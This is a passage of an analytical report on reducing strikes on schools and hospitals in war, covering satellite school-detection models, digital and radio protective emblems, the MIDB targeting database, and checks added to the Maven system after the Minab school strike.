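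They started with the coordinates in government school lists and added schools from OpenStreetMap and Overture Maps, another open map. After removing duplicates and points in uninhabited places, they downloaded a satellite image of the 300 by 300 metre area around each school. They labelled each image as a whole, as either containing a school or not, which took less work than outlining the buildings.

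As examples of non-schools, Tingzon and colleagues used hospitals, churches, hotels and offices, and added random points in populated areas, assuming few would be schools. They collected two non-schools for every school and discarded any non-school within 300 metres of a known school. Earlier researchers had often used forests, deserts and lakes, which are easy to tell from schools, and this inflated their models' scores.

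For each country, the researchers averaged the outputs of three types of network and set a threshold that favoured recall over precision. They reasoned that a reviewer can delete a false alarm more easily than find a school the model missed. The results below come from the 10% of images held back for testing.

| Country | Schools in the data set | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 6,398 | 99.7 | 94.0 |
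| Rwanda | 2,551 | 99.6 | 91.0 |
| Zimbabwe | 3,931 | 99.2 | 91.9 |
| Benin | 4,034 | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| Ghana | 7,425 | 98.5 | 90.5 |
| Malawi | 3,111 | 97.6 | 87.2 |
| South Sudan | 1,580 | 97.5 | 91.4 |
| Botswana | 868 | 96.8 | 92.9 |
| Kenya | 5,074 | 95.2 | 97.0 |
| Namibia | 1,692 | 92.2 | 88.5 |

At these rates, the model for Senegal would miss 3 schools in every 1,000 and the one for Namibia 78.

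There are several reasons to expect worse results in practice. The researchers picked each country's best model by its score on the test pictures, which makes that score somewhat too high. They also divided the pictures at random within each country, so a test school might stand a few kilometres from similar schools in the training set. Models trained on one country did well mainly in nearby countries, such as Benin and Ghana, although a single model trained on all ten countries worked well everywhere. Because the researchers did not divide the pictures by date, the scores do not measure how the models would perform after five years without an update.

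Precision also depends on how rare schools are. In the Senegal test, the model wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the non-schools. The test had two non-schools for every school, so this produced few false alarms. If only one picture in 50 contained a school, the same error rate would give about 1,560 false alarms for every 997 schools found, and precision would fall from 94 per cent to 39 per cent.

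The nationwide trial in Senegal gives a better idea of how the model performs in ordinary use. At a stricter threshold than in the table, the model marked 12,352 places as schools, while the cleaned government list had 9,033. Of these, 6,983 matched to within 250 metres, so the model found about 77 per cent of the listed schools, far below the 99.7 per cent in the test. Some of the 2,050 unmatched list entries were schools the model had missed, and others had coordinates far from any school. The 5,369 unmatched predictions included both false alarms and real schools that the government had not mapped. Nobody could tell how many belonged to each group without checking them one by one.

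#### Typical errors

False alarms were more likely in cities, where hospitals, mosques and government buildings can look like schools from above. The features that identify a school are mostly outside the classrooms: playgrounds, sports fields, basketball courts and groups of similar buildings around open ground. Fibaek, Riley and colleagues (2025) found in *A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping Using Earth Observation* that when software highlighted the part of an image that most influenced a model, it often highlighted the playground and not the school building. A model that depends on playgrounds may miss schools without them.

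These models cannot count pupils in a yard, because a child would be smaller than one pixel. In the original images of the ten countries, each pixel covered 60 centimetres of ground, but the researchers shrank the images before giving them to the networks, which increased this to about 1.3 metres.

Fibaek and colleagues, working for the European Space Agency and UNICEF, used 10,000 schools and 10,000 non-schools from across Africa. Their non-schools are closer to the problem of targeting because they include military and healthcare sites as well as shops, offices and churches. Their image model was right 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing, but they published no separate figure for telling schools from military sites. They also tried free satellite images with 10-metre pixels to save money, but dropped them because they added so little.

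This research uses hospitals only as examples of buildings that are not schools. Protecting hospitals would require a separate model, and the F1 scores of 0.39 to 0.46 for hospitals in Christie and colleagues' data suggest that it would be harder to build than one for schools.

In countries with few labelled satellite images, researchers can start from a model trained elsewhere. Elmimouni, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *Signal from Space*, adapted object detectors to find schools and mobile-phone towers in Lesotho using a small number of local labels, and reported strong performance. This approach could help in a war zone where nobody has mapped the schools, if someone can still supply a few reliable local examples.

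### What public maps leave out

Giga exists partly because official school records are incomplete. According to Tingzon and colleagues, Senegal's government estimated that about 20 per cent of its schools had no location in the official data. In Kenya, only about 7,000 of an estimated 33,000 schools had satellite coordinates. Governments usually know a school's name but may not have its location on record. Unmapped schools are most often in rural and remote areas.

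Coordinates can also be wrong. Officials sometimes record a position at the outer gate, on the nearest road or in a neighbouring field. When they have no position, some enter the centre of the administrative district. Tingzon and colleagues found many points several hundred metres from the school building. In Kunduz, the hospital and the intended target were only about 400 metres apart.

Mapping projects have filled some of the gaps. The survey *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024) describes a project in which the company Development Seed and UNICEF mapped 23,100 previously unmapped schools in seven months, across eight countries including Kenya, Niger and Uzbekistan. A model flagged likely schools, and a data team reviewed them.

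There is less evidence about health facilities. Tingzon and colleagues had too few mapped hospitals, churches, hotels and offices to use as non-schools, and in low- and middle-income countries the known schools could outnumber all of these combined. Christie and colleagues complained about missing and incorrect OpenStreetMap labels for buildings of every kind. Neither team measured what share of clinics appears on public maps.

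Outdated map entries are harder to measure than missing ones, because an entry often does not show when anyone last confirmed it. Fibaek and colleagues list outdated records among the problems in much of Africa, especially in remote and conflict-affected areas. Fighting stops officials from visiting schools, and also closes, moves and destroys them. Anyone who checks targets against public maps can therefore treat a mapped school as a good reason to stop, but should not take an empty space as a sign that no school is there.

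### Sites that have changed from military to civilian use

All of these models would be weakest on a case like a former barracks that is now a school, and their designers had little reason to include such cases.

The labels may describe the wrong period. In Christie and colleagues' collection, each site's initial label comes from a map of its present use, and annotators then look at pictures from several years. If a school opened in a barracks in 2015 and the building looks much the same, an annotator could easily draw a box around it in the 2012 picture and leave the label "educational institution". If the map is old, a recent picture can be labelled with a former use, as with the outdated depot labels described earlier. Fibaek and colleagues took their military examples of non-schools from OpenStreetMap and left out any whose name contained a school-related word. That removes a building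 mapped as "Army School", but not a school still mapped as a barracks.

Researchers also remove the hardest examples. Tingzon and colleagues looked at every picture of a known school and removed those in which the school was absent or could not be distinguished from the buildings around it. This makes sense for training a detector, since such pictures would mostly add noise, but it means the recall figures apply only to schools that a person can recognise from above. Tingzon and colleagues do not say how many pictures they removed. Suppose 20 schools in every 100 look like the buildings around them, and a model finds 97.5 per cent of the other 80 and none of the 20. Its published recall would be 97.5 per cent, but its recall over all the schools would be 78 per cent.

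Schools next to military sites are missing for another reason. The team discarded non-schools near a known school, so none of the training images labelled "no school" showed a barracks close to a school. The models might flag the whole area as containing a school, which would at least prompt a closer look, but they were not trained to tell the school from the barracks.

WILDS and Wild-Time do not test for conversions either, despite their emphasis on time, because their training and test sites are different places. A model passes if it recognises a school in a 2017 image after training on images of other schools from before 2013. It never has to detect that a particular building has stopped being a barracks. The school maps have a similar gap. Fibaek and colleagues map schools at one point in time and leave tracking openings and closures to future work.

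Detectors should still be able to recognise some converted buildings. The pitch and play markings at the Minab school were close to the features that school detectors rely on. A detector trained on Iranian schools and given a recent image would have had a fair chance of flagging it. None of these studies tested anything similar, so there is no figure for that chance.

An image model has much less evidence to use when a school's exterior has not changed. To get round this, Christie and colleagues suggest using the time each picture was taken. An office car park fills during business hours while a residential one empties, so several pictures taken at known times could distinguish two buildings that look alike in any single picture. The same method might distinguish a school from a barracks by comparing activity on mornings, weekends and holidays. It would require many pictures, taken at the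 right hours and sharper than those the school-mapping models use. More than a fifth of the sites in Christie and colleagues' collection have only one picture.

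## Emblems that machines can read

An image model cannot distinguish a school from a barracks if the two look the same from above. A mark on the roof could show the difference, because the people inside would be using it to declare what the building is for. Medical services have used the red cross this way since 1864, and the red crescent and red crystal now have the same legal meaning.

A fixed symbol also reduces the problem of outdated models. Hospitals built in 2026 may look unlike those of 2015, but the red cross has not changed, so a detector trained on old pictures of it should still recognise it. A fixed symbol does not help with outdated images, which cannot show a cross that staff painted after the images were taken.

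### Finding a painted cross

In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) applied a common object detector, Faster R-CNN, to video of a mobile military hospital. The detector first proposes regions of each frame that may contain an object, then labels them. It drew boxes around tents and trucks, and around the red crosses on them. Where the box for a cross lay inside the box for a tent, a simple rule could classify the tent as carrying the emblem.

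The researchers want to use such software as a safeguard that can hold back a strike but never start one. If the crew overlooks a cross and the software finds it, someone has a chance to stop the strike. The drawback for the military is that a false alarm may prevent a lawful attack.

The demonstration shows that an ordinary detector can find clear emblems in one setting. The description gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate, and no results for different distances, angles or weather. Devitt and colleagues suggest that the technology could have saved medical workers in Yemen, but testing that claim would require footage from the attacks there.

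Those attacks also show the limits of painted emblems. Hospitals in Yemen had displayed a red crescent and reported their positions, and the Saudi-led coalition still bombed them, mostly during dynamic targeting. Devitt and colleagues point out that dust, cloud and darkness can hide an emblem, and that a coloured marking may not stand out to a pilot using an infrared sensor. In a satellite image with 60-centimetre pixels, a cross five metres wide spans only about eight pixels, and one on an ambulance door does not appear at all.

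### A marking for radar and radio

Some weapons fly so far that their operators never see the building they hit. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, propose that the weapon itself should detect a protected site, in these steps:

1. The hospital broadcasts a radar signal.
2. The approaching weapon finds its own position by GPS and uses the signal to locate the transmitter.
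3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site has that position.
4. If so, the weapon sends a radio query to an RFID tag on the building, a small chip that replies with an identity number.
5. If the tag replies, the weapon breaks off and steers away. An operator decides unclear cases.

The researchers propose a design but report no experiments, and the timing looks difficult. They roughly estimate that some radar signals have a range of about 100 kilometres, while RFID has a range of between a few metres and 2 kilometres. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 2 kilometres in eight seconds, which leaves little time to complete the exchange and turn away.

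Every army would also have to fit the sensors to new weapons and refit or retire old ones. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that an army could switch the feature off and blame a software fault, or that someone could jam the hospital's signal.

The database query helps to expose impostors, but it also reintroduces the problem of outdated records. If a clinic opened last month and nobody has registered it, the weapon will receive a genuine signal but find no matching entry. The operator should then treat the signal as a reason to hold fire, because the database may be out of date.

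### What the digital emblem marks

Since 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has been developing a digital emblem, which has reached trials. It marks the computer systems of hospitals and humanitarian organisations, not their buildings, and is meant to warn people who attack computers. The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes its purpose as signalling protection in cyberspace.

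The technical design is called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM). *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) applies the emblem to network-connected services, identified by domain name or internet address. The format has no field for a building's coordinates, and a hospital's patient records may be on a server in another city, so an officer planning an air strike could not use the emblem to find the hospital.

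The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on digital emblems with a broader remit. The group's draft list of requirements, *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), includes places and physical objects in its general definition of what an emblem might mark, but it covers only digital services for the emblems of the law of war.

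#### Issuing and checking an emblem

The hospital creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key for signing and publishes the public key so that anyone can check its signatures. An authority, such as a government, then signs an endorsement stating that the public key belongs to the hospital and that the hospital may issue emblems. The endorsement can limit which addresses the hospital may mark and how long each emblem lasts.

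Next the hospital signs the emblem, which lists the protected addresses and when it was issued, takes effect and expires. Before an attack, a military cyber unit would retrieve the emblem, check the signatures, the dates and the chain of endorsements, and confirm that the marked addresses fall within the authority's limits. If someone has changed an address since the hospital signed, the signature no longer matches.

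The unit decides which authorities to trust, perhaps its own government or an ally's. Linker ranks an emblem endorsed by a trusted authority highest and strongly advises against accepting one signed only with an unknown key. In an emergency, a hospital without the full set-up could pass its public key to the military in another way.

Fainchtein and colleagues also require that the owner of a marked system cannot detect when an attacker checks for an emblem. If checking alerted the target, attackers would soon stop doing it, and an enemy could use false emblems to get warning of attacks.

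Signatures do not prevent every kind of fraud. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) warns that someone could copy a fixed emblem to an unprotected device, or route military traffic through a protected one. Because an ADEM emblem lists the addresses it covers, a copy at another address should fail the check. Such routing would still be possible. The paper proposes generating a fresh proof of protection each time instead of using a fixed emblem.

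#### Status in 2026

No recognised digital emblem exists yet. ETH Zurich developed the prototype, and according to Swiss Cyber Storm's *The digital emblem signaling legal protection in cyberspace*, its first test with NATO took place during a military exercise in 2025. Several national Red Cross societies have also tried it. The Red Cross committee presented it publicly on 9 July 2026, and Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that further testing will take several years.

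Standards for machine-readable emblems are at an early stage. According to IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem) Internet Drafts*, the working group planned a last call for comments on its requirements in November 2025, but it was still revising them in June 2026. The architecture and protocol will follow. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has a technical report due in January 2028, according to ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

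The project has diplomatic support but no treaty. In 2024 an international conference of governments and Red Cross organisations adopted by consensus a resolution encouraging the work. To give the emblem legal force, states could amend the technical annex to Additional Protocol I or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. The annex already contains a similar addition, a flashing blue light for medical aircraft at night, when a painted cross is invisible.

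It is still undecided who would certify that an organisation qualifies, as Swissinfo's *Nouvelle étape au CICR vers un emblème humanitaire numérique* reported in July. On 2 November 2026 the committee presented the project at an internet conference in Wuzhen, China, after the conference selected it as an outstanding case, according to ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). This publicised the emblem but did not give it legal recognition.

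### Who keeps the signal current?

A signal that a hospital sent this morning is newer than a database entry from 2015, but such signals stay current only if somebody issues them, renews them and withdraws them when the hospital moves.

The sample emblem in Linker's specification is valid for about 31 days. Suppose a beacon on a clinic were valid for the same period, and the clinic moved on the fifth day but left the beacon behind. The old building would appear protected for up to 26 more days, and the new one would be unmarked until staff installed another beacon.

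A one-day emblem would limit the false signal to a day. But if the clinic lost power or its internet connection for two days, its marking would lapse with patients still inside. Such failures are common in war, so very short validity periods could remove protection signals where people most need them.

An authority can also revoke an emblem early, but this works only if the people checking the emblem learn of the revocation. Fainchtein and colleagues warn that someone might replay an emblem after its owner has removed it. Even so, an emblem with an expiry date is better than an ordinary target record, which staff may still use ten years after its last edit.

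Hinck and colleagues would give the International Committee of the Red Cross central responsibility for issuing and revoking emblems, since it is neutral and already has a similar role with painted emblems. The IETF draft rules out any central authority for emblems under the law of war and leaves authorisation to states, parties to a conflict and other competent bodies. A central office would be easier to check but could fall behind in a large war. Local authorities may know sooner that a clinic has moved, but an enemy has less reason to trust them.

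### Schools, fear and false markings

The main difficulty for schools is that none of these emblems is meant for them. The emblems in the IETF draft cover medical services, cultural property, civil defence, and installations such as dams whose destruction could release dangerous forces. The draft mentions schools only as a group that could get an emblem later. Heise's *DIEM* reports that participants at the working group's meeting could not agree on whether to begin with the Red Cross alone.

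Creating a school emblem would be harder than adding a category to the software. If soldiers took over a school, somebody would have to withdraw the emblem, and the head teacher might not be free to do it.

The Whiteflag protocol, an open standard for sending messages about protected sites, comes closer to what a school needs. Devitt and colleagues recommend it as part of a wider warning network. An organisation can post a signed message on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, and can encrypt the message for chosen recipients only. Early testing showed that the protocol works technically, but it still needed operational trials. Nobody can erase an old message, so a school that moves must post a correction, and the military must read both.

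Hospitals have reason to worry that a marking will help an enemy find them. Devitt and colleagues cite reporting that Russia and Syria attacked medical facilities intentionally. Swissinfo reported a reply to this worry from Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He said people could have had the same fear for marked ambulances in 1864, and that the marking made them safer. ICRC (2022) argued that a digital emblem might expose systems to less sophisticated attackers, but that such attackers can do less damage.

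The second reply may hold for computer networks, but it is weak for buildings, because shelling a hospital with a mortar takes little sophistication. The IETF draft, by contrast, acknowledges that an emblem can increase the risk of attack and requires that the emblem's owner be able to remove it. The people who run a physical site should likewise decide whether to display one.

An army could falsely mark an ammunition store with a hospital's signal. The law already forbids this, and an authority could revoke the emblem. But Hinck and colleagues note that a false radio signal leaves little for people on the ground to see, whereas they can photograph a false red cross. Cheating would also become more rewarding if weapons automatically turned away from marked buildings. A valid signature proves only who made the claim, so commanders would still need other intelligence about what is inside the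 building and a way to challenge a suspicious marking.

No marking can stop an attacker who wants to hit a hospital. Speakers in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 Modern Warfare Timeless Emblems* answered that emblems usually work and that the news covers the exceptions. That is plausible but hard to verify, since attacks that never happen leave no record. In Swissinfo's *How do the Geneva conventions work in a cyber war?*, Philippe Stoll, who works on the project, made the more modest claim that attackers could no longer say they did not know.

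Secret checking weakens that argument. Investigators might prove that an emblem was available at the time of an attack, but the hospital would have no evidence that the attackers looked at it, because only the attackers' own logs could contain that evidence. Proof of availability would still be useful if forces in an armed conflict have a duty to check, as Fainchtein and colleagues assume.

### When there is no emblem

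A missing emblem should never count as evidence that a building is in military use. Emblems only show legal protection that already exists, so an unmarked hospital is still protected. Many humanitarian medical organisations use their own logos even when they could use the red cross or red crescent. A hospital may also have removed its emblem out of fear, or the detector may have missed it. The signal from a radio marking may have expired or been jammed.

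Schools and barracks both normally lack these emblems, so the absence of an emblem cannot help to distinguish a school from a barracks. It makes an unknown building somewhat less likely to be a hospital, but the building could still be a house, a shop or a school.

Suppose a town has 10,000 civilian buildings and 20 military ones. Ten of the civilian buildings are hospitals, and six of those carry an emblem. Military buildings make up 0.1996 per cent of all the buildings and 0.1997 per cent of the unmarked ones.

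For soldiers and medics on the move, Hinck and colleagues propose tagging weapons instead of marking protected people. An approaching weapon would treat any unit without a tag as protected. Every country would have to tag every portable weapon, which is unlikely, but a missing signal would at least lead the approaching weapon to hold fire.

When targeting software detects an emblem marking a building, it should halt the strike pending review. It should give no weight to the absence of an emblem. An on-screen message reading "no emblem found" could still reassure a hurried reviewer, so the display should show only the emblems the software has found.

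## The checks added after Minab

Most protected buildings carry no emblem, so targeting staff have to use other evidence to work out what each building is. After the strike on the Minab school, US Central Command (Centcom) changed how its staff identify buildings. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of a September Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to the Maven Smart System.

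### What Maven can now flag

The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a planned target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Centcom has added more open-source intelligence, such as public maps and websites, to give analysts a clearer picture of civilian activity around a target. It has also tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

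A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions look for "factors that would disqualify a target" and for errors that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many. Judging that result would also require knowing how many errors the target list contained, since catching 20 of 22 would be good but catching 20 of 200 would be poor. False alarms matter too, because staff may stop reading the flags if they find that most are mistaken.

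Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, so a flag has no effect until somebody acts on it. It is not publicly known whether commanders can bypass the new flags as they reportedly bypassed the earlier alerts about old intelligence. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of the same Bloomberg report, adds that some defence officials and experts privately consider the risk of another Minab still high. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), so outsiders cannot yet compare the changes with the causes investigators found.

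Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative intelligence databases on its own. If it flags a school and staff take the building off today's target list, the database may still list the building as a naval facility. A planner at another command could start from that entry next year, and the query that builds the no-strike list would still leave the school out. Maven would have to catch the same error each time, and planners who don't use it would get no warning.

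The restriction is sensible because many other military systems read the same database, so a wrong correction by the software would spread to all of them. A reasonable compromise would be for Maven to draft a correction with its evidence attached, and for the analyst responsible for the record to approve or reject it.

### The database behind the target lists

The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Pentagon's latest targeting doctrine calls it the national database for all target lists and no-strike lists. It is also a baseline source on installations, military forces and concentrations of population. A record might contain a satellite photo with an Excel spreadsheet, according to ClearanceJobs' *DIA ramps up new database on foreign military capabilities* (2023). Analysts often have to enter information by hand, so when a building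 changes use, somebody must notice, find the record and edit it.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, cannot give every country and every kind of site the same attention. The New York Times (2026) reported that the agency had historically concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and that Iran's navy had not been a top priority. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it.

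There were also too few targeting specialists. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, said targeting had become a moribund career field during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB as "unable to meet current needs" in *Defense Intelligence* (2020). The Defense Intelligence Agency had begun work in 2018 on a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). GAO found that the agency had not planned adequately for continuing contact with the people who produce, contribute and use the intelligence, and argued that such contact could expose deficiencies early. Analysts who recorded remarks in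 tools with no link to MIDB would have been well placed to point out the missing link.

The schedule for MARS has slipped repeatedly. In November 2023 the agency's director expected a first working version in spring 2024 and full capability in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2023). By October 2024 the forecast for full operation had moved to 2026 (Defense One, 2024). In June 2026 both databases were in use, but the complete move to MARS was years behind schedule and authoritative targeting data still relied on MIDB.

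Replacing MIDB with MARS is difficult partly because so many applications depend on the old database. OODA Loop's *Updating Defense Intelligence Agency's Data Base* reports that there are hundreds, some of them old themselves, and that engineers must test every link. They are building MARS alongside MIDB, so until they finish, a correction to one database must also be made in the other.

MARS should make scattered information easier to find. Kathy Bukolt, who leads the programme, told SIGNAL Media that analysts once had to know every database that might hold something useful, and that MARS puts the information one or two clicks away. That could have helped a later reviewer find the 2019 remark about Minab, if MARS drew on the tool that held it. But if engineers copy the entry "naval facility" from MIDB into MARS, they copy the error too, and if the new record shows only the transfer date,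 the entry will look recent.

Whichever database the military uses, somebody still has to find and correct outdated records. Four methods could help: expiry dates, image comparison, checks against public listings, and a system for alerting the right analyst to evidence that contradicts a record. The conclusions about Minab that follow are inferences from the published facts about the site.

### Expiry dates on records

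Each record would show the date on which an analyst last confirmed the site's function, separate from the date of the last edit. Otherwise, correcting a spelling mistake would make a ten-year-old label look new. The military would set how long a confirmation stayed valid for each type of site, with a shorter period for a mobile launcher than for a building. When that period ended, the software would either warn users or prevent them from proposing the site as a target. An analyst would then examine new evidence and confirm or change the function, which would start a new period.

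A shorter lifetime means fewer wrong records but more work for analysts. Suppose that 1 per cent of recorded military sites pass into civilian use each year. If analysts recheck each record every ten years, about 5 per cent of the records will be wrong at any time, because a change goes unnoticed for five years on average. Checking every two years cuts the share to about 1 per cent but takes five times as much work. Both figures assume that analysts notice every change when they check.

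The reviews of the Minab entry after 2019 did not correct it. If each review had also reset an expiry date, the entry could have looked current in February 2026, and the error would have been harder to find. An analyst should therefore be able to renew a record only by attaching dated evidence of how people use the site now.

Under that rule, the Minab record would almost certainly have expired before the war. A warning alone would probably have achieved little, since commanders bypassed the alerts they already had, but a block would have forced someone to look at the site or sign a waiver.

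CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, so a strict block on targets with old intelligence would have stopped a large part of the list at once, days before the attack. Under that pressure, a commander might waive the rule for the whole list. Requiring a separate waiver for each site, with a reason, would slow the process and record who had accepted the risk.

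### Comparing old and new images

Change detection would compare the image behind the record with a current one:

1. The software retrieves the picture from which an analyst originally identified the site, and a recent picture of the same place, preferably from the same season and time of day.
2. It aligns them so that each pixel covers the same ground in both.
3. It marks the differences and filters out shadows, vegetation and parked vehicles.
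4. An analyst examines the remaining differences and decides whether the site's function may have changed.

The result depends heavily on the older image. According to the New York Times, targeting officials were using imagery from about 2019, when the school was already separate from the base.

| Older picture | Main differences by February 2026 | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, with the building inside the compound | Separating walls, entrances, football pitch and painted markings | A flag on the school |
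| 2019, with the school already separate | The clinic's boundary wall, built in 2022–2023 | A flag on the clinic, and perhaps none on the school |

A comparison with the 2019 picture might still have saved the school if the flag on the clinic had led an analyst to look at the rest of the compound. A comparison with the 2013 picture would have had a much better chance of saving it. Software that compares today's picture only with the most recent earlier one could miss every change that happened before the earlier picture was taken.

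Frequent comparisons can also fail. An analyst who compared each year's picture of the Minab site only with the previous year's would have seen a wall one year and some paint another, and could have explained each as routine work on a base. Analysts need to see everything that has changed since the original identification.

Many flagged changes will be harmless, because armies often put up sheds and repair roofs. A second model could check whether the altered site now looks like a school. The model that Fibaek and colleagues tested in 2025 was right 83.2 per cent of the time on single images from Africa. If it made errors at the same rate on military sites, it would wrongly flag 168 out of 1,000. At 15 minutes each, an analyst would need 42 hours to clear them, which is manageable for a team. The civilian figure may not apply to Iranian bases. Neither the model nor the comparison would detect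 a school that had moved into a barracks without altering the outside.

### Checking public maps and listings

An automated check would search public maps, business directories, official school lists and websites for anything within the target's outline, then compare the descriptions with the target's record. If the record listed a "naval facility" and a map showed an "elementary school", an analyst would receive both descriptions and have to resolve the conflict. Some targeting experts have suggested such a check against Google Maps, and in June the Pentagon introduced a similar project using AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

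Checking a target against public maps and websites is the method most likely to have exposed the error at Minab. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* describes the school as visible on Google Maps at the time of the strike, with an active website. The check would have required only a search that could handle Persian names and a rule that a conflicting description must reach an analyst, with no need for an old image or a suspicious reviewer.

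The match could still have failed if the search distance was wrong. The school was less than 100 yards from the naval installation, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A search within 50 metres of the building would have found an accurate map pin but missed one placed at a distant gate. Widening the search to 300 metres would allow for poor coordinates, but it would cover 36 times the area and also match the school to the naval buildings next door.

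Staff might then read the flag as "school near target" and pass it to the analyst who estimates collateral damage. That analyst takes the target's identity as given, so the flag should require a decision on which building the listing describes.

The method typically fails because a listing is missing, since public maps leave out many schools, especially in rural areas. Public listings can also be old or deliberately false. An army could mark an ammunition store as a school on an open map, so a listing should prompt a review rather than count as proof. Staff who searched a public website for every planned target might also reveal the target list. They could search downloaded copies instead, but those would go out of date, so the military would need to refresh them and show their dates.

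### Sending contrary evidence to the record's owner

The analyst who noticed changes at Minab in 2019 already had the evidence. It needed to reach someone who could edit the record. A routing system would work in four steps:

1. Whenever an analyst writes a remark about a place, in any tool, the software attaches the site's identification number to it.
2. It sends the remark to the named owner of the MIDB record and marks the record "disputed" wherever it appears, including in Maven.
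3. The owner has a fixed time to correct the record or to reject the remark with a written reason.
4. If the owner does not answer, the matter goes to a supervisor and the record stays disputed.

The military is a long way from having one. Its own doctrine acknowledges that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for targeting systems.

With routing in place, the Minab record would almost certainly have carried a dispute mark from 2019. Later reviewers would have seen that a colleague had noticed something, and they might have looked more carefully. It is less certain that the owner would have corrected the label, since a busy owner could have taken a remark about new construction to mean routine work on a base.

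The main danger is that analysts may produce thousands of trivial remarks, and owners who must answer them all will start rejecting them by habit. Remarks about low-priority sites, such as Iran's naval bases, would wait longest for an answer. Software could sort the remarks to put any that hint at a school, clinic or separate civilian entrance first. Rejected remarks should stay visible to later reviewers, since the owner may have been wrong.

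A search of public listings can find a school that nobody has noticed, but the database stays unchanged unless the result reaches the database's owner. A routing system can deliver that result, though it cannot find unnoticed schools itself. Centcom's new flags would therefore be more useful if combined with a routing system. An analyst who confirmed that a target was a school could then correct the record for every command, including those that do not use Maven.

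### The case for and against more AI

Supporters of AI checks can point out that repeated human reviews failed at Minab. Software can run the same search on the thousandth target as on the first, and it can read Persian websites that an English-speaking analyst would skip. The shortage of targeting specialists that Shanahan described strengthens this argument, because the realistic alternative to an automated check may be no check.

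That argument depends on the software reading evidence from outside the military's own files. A language model might review a target folder containing a database extract, an image caption and a planning memo, all of which describe the site as a naval facility. If the caption and the memo both took that description from MIDB, the three documents contain only one source, but the model may report that the evidence is consistent. Staff made the same mistake before the Belgrade bombing, when they compared two sets of coordinates that came from one estimate. The software could reduce this risk by tracing each statement to the original observation and counting that observation once.

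The other objection is that reviewers may trust Maven too much. Some Centcom personnel had expected it to flag stale information even before it could. Now that it does flag some, they have better grounds for relying on it, and a target without a flag will look safer than before. If the software misses a school, a reviewer may give the building less attention than if Maven had no such function.

Commanders could also use the time saved to approve more targets. Critics at a Washington hearing on 16 September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. To do that, they need time and information from sources other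 than the machine. Shanahan, who helped bring AI into American targeting, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

There is a strong case for using AI to look for reasons to doubt a target, because a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to check and a correct one may save a school. The case is much weaker when staff treat a clean result as confirmation of the target. Maven could discourage this by listing the sources it searched and the date of each, instead of showing a message such as "no anomalies found". A reviewer who saw that it had searched only the target folder and a two-year-old copy of one map would know to open a recent image.

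## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Several people reviewed the Minab building after 2019 without correcting its label. If there were four reviews, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of catching the error, all four would have missed it only about 6 per cent of the time. The reviewers more probably shared a source or an assumption, and if so, a fifth reviewer working the same way would have added little.

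From 2022 the US military tried adding people with a different job, which was to look for civilians.

### The civilian-harm teams

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after US forces mistook an aid worker for a militant. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Biden administration responded by building up the Pentagon's ability to prevent such harm. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* recounts that the resulting programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, also followed years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. The programme placed staff inside the regional commands and had a central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

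*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the 2022 strategy called for real-time mapping of civilians' locations and closer risk analysis before an attack. The teams also assessed whether noncombatants were present at a target and worked out less dangerous ways to strike it. A less dangerous strike can save lives even when the target is misidentified. If planners had moved the Minab strike to the middle of the night, for whatever reason, the missiles would have destroyed an empty school.

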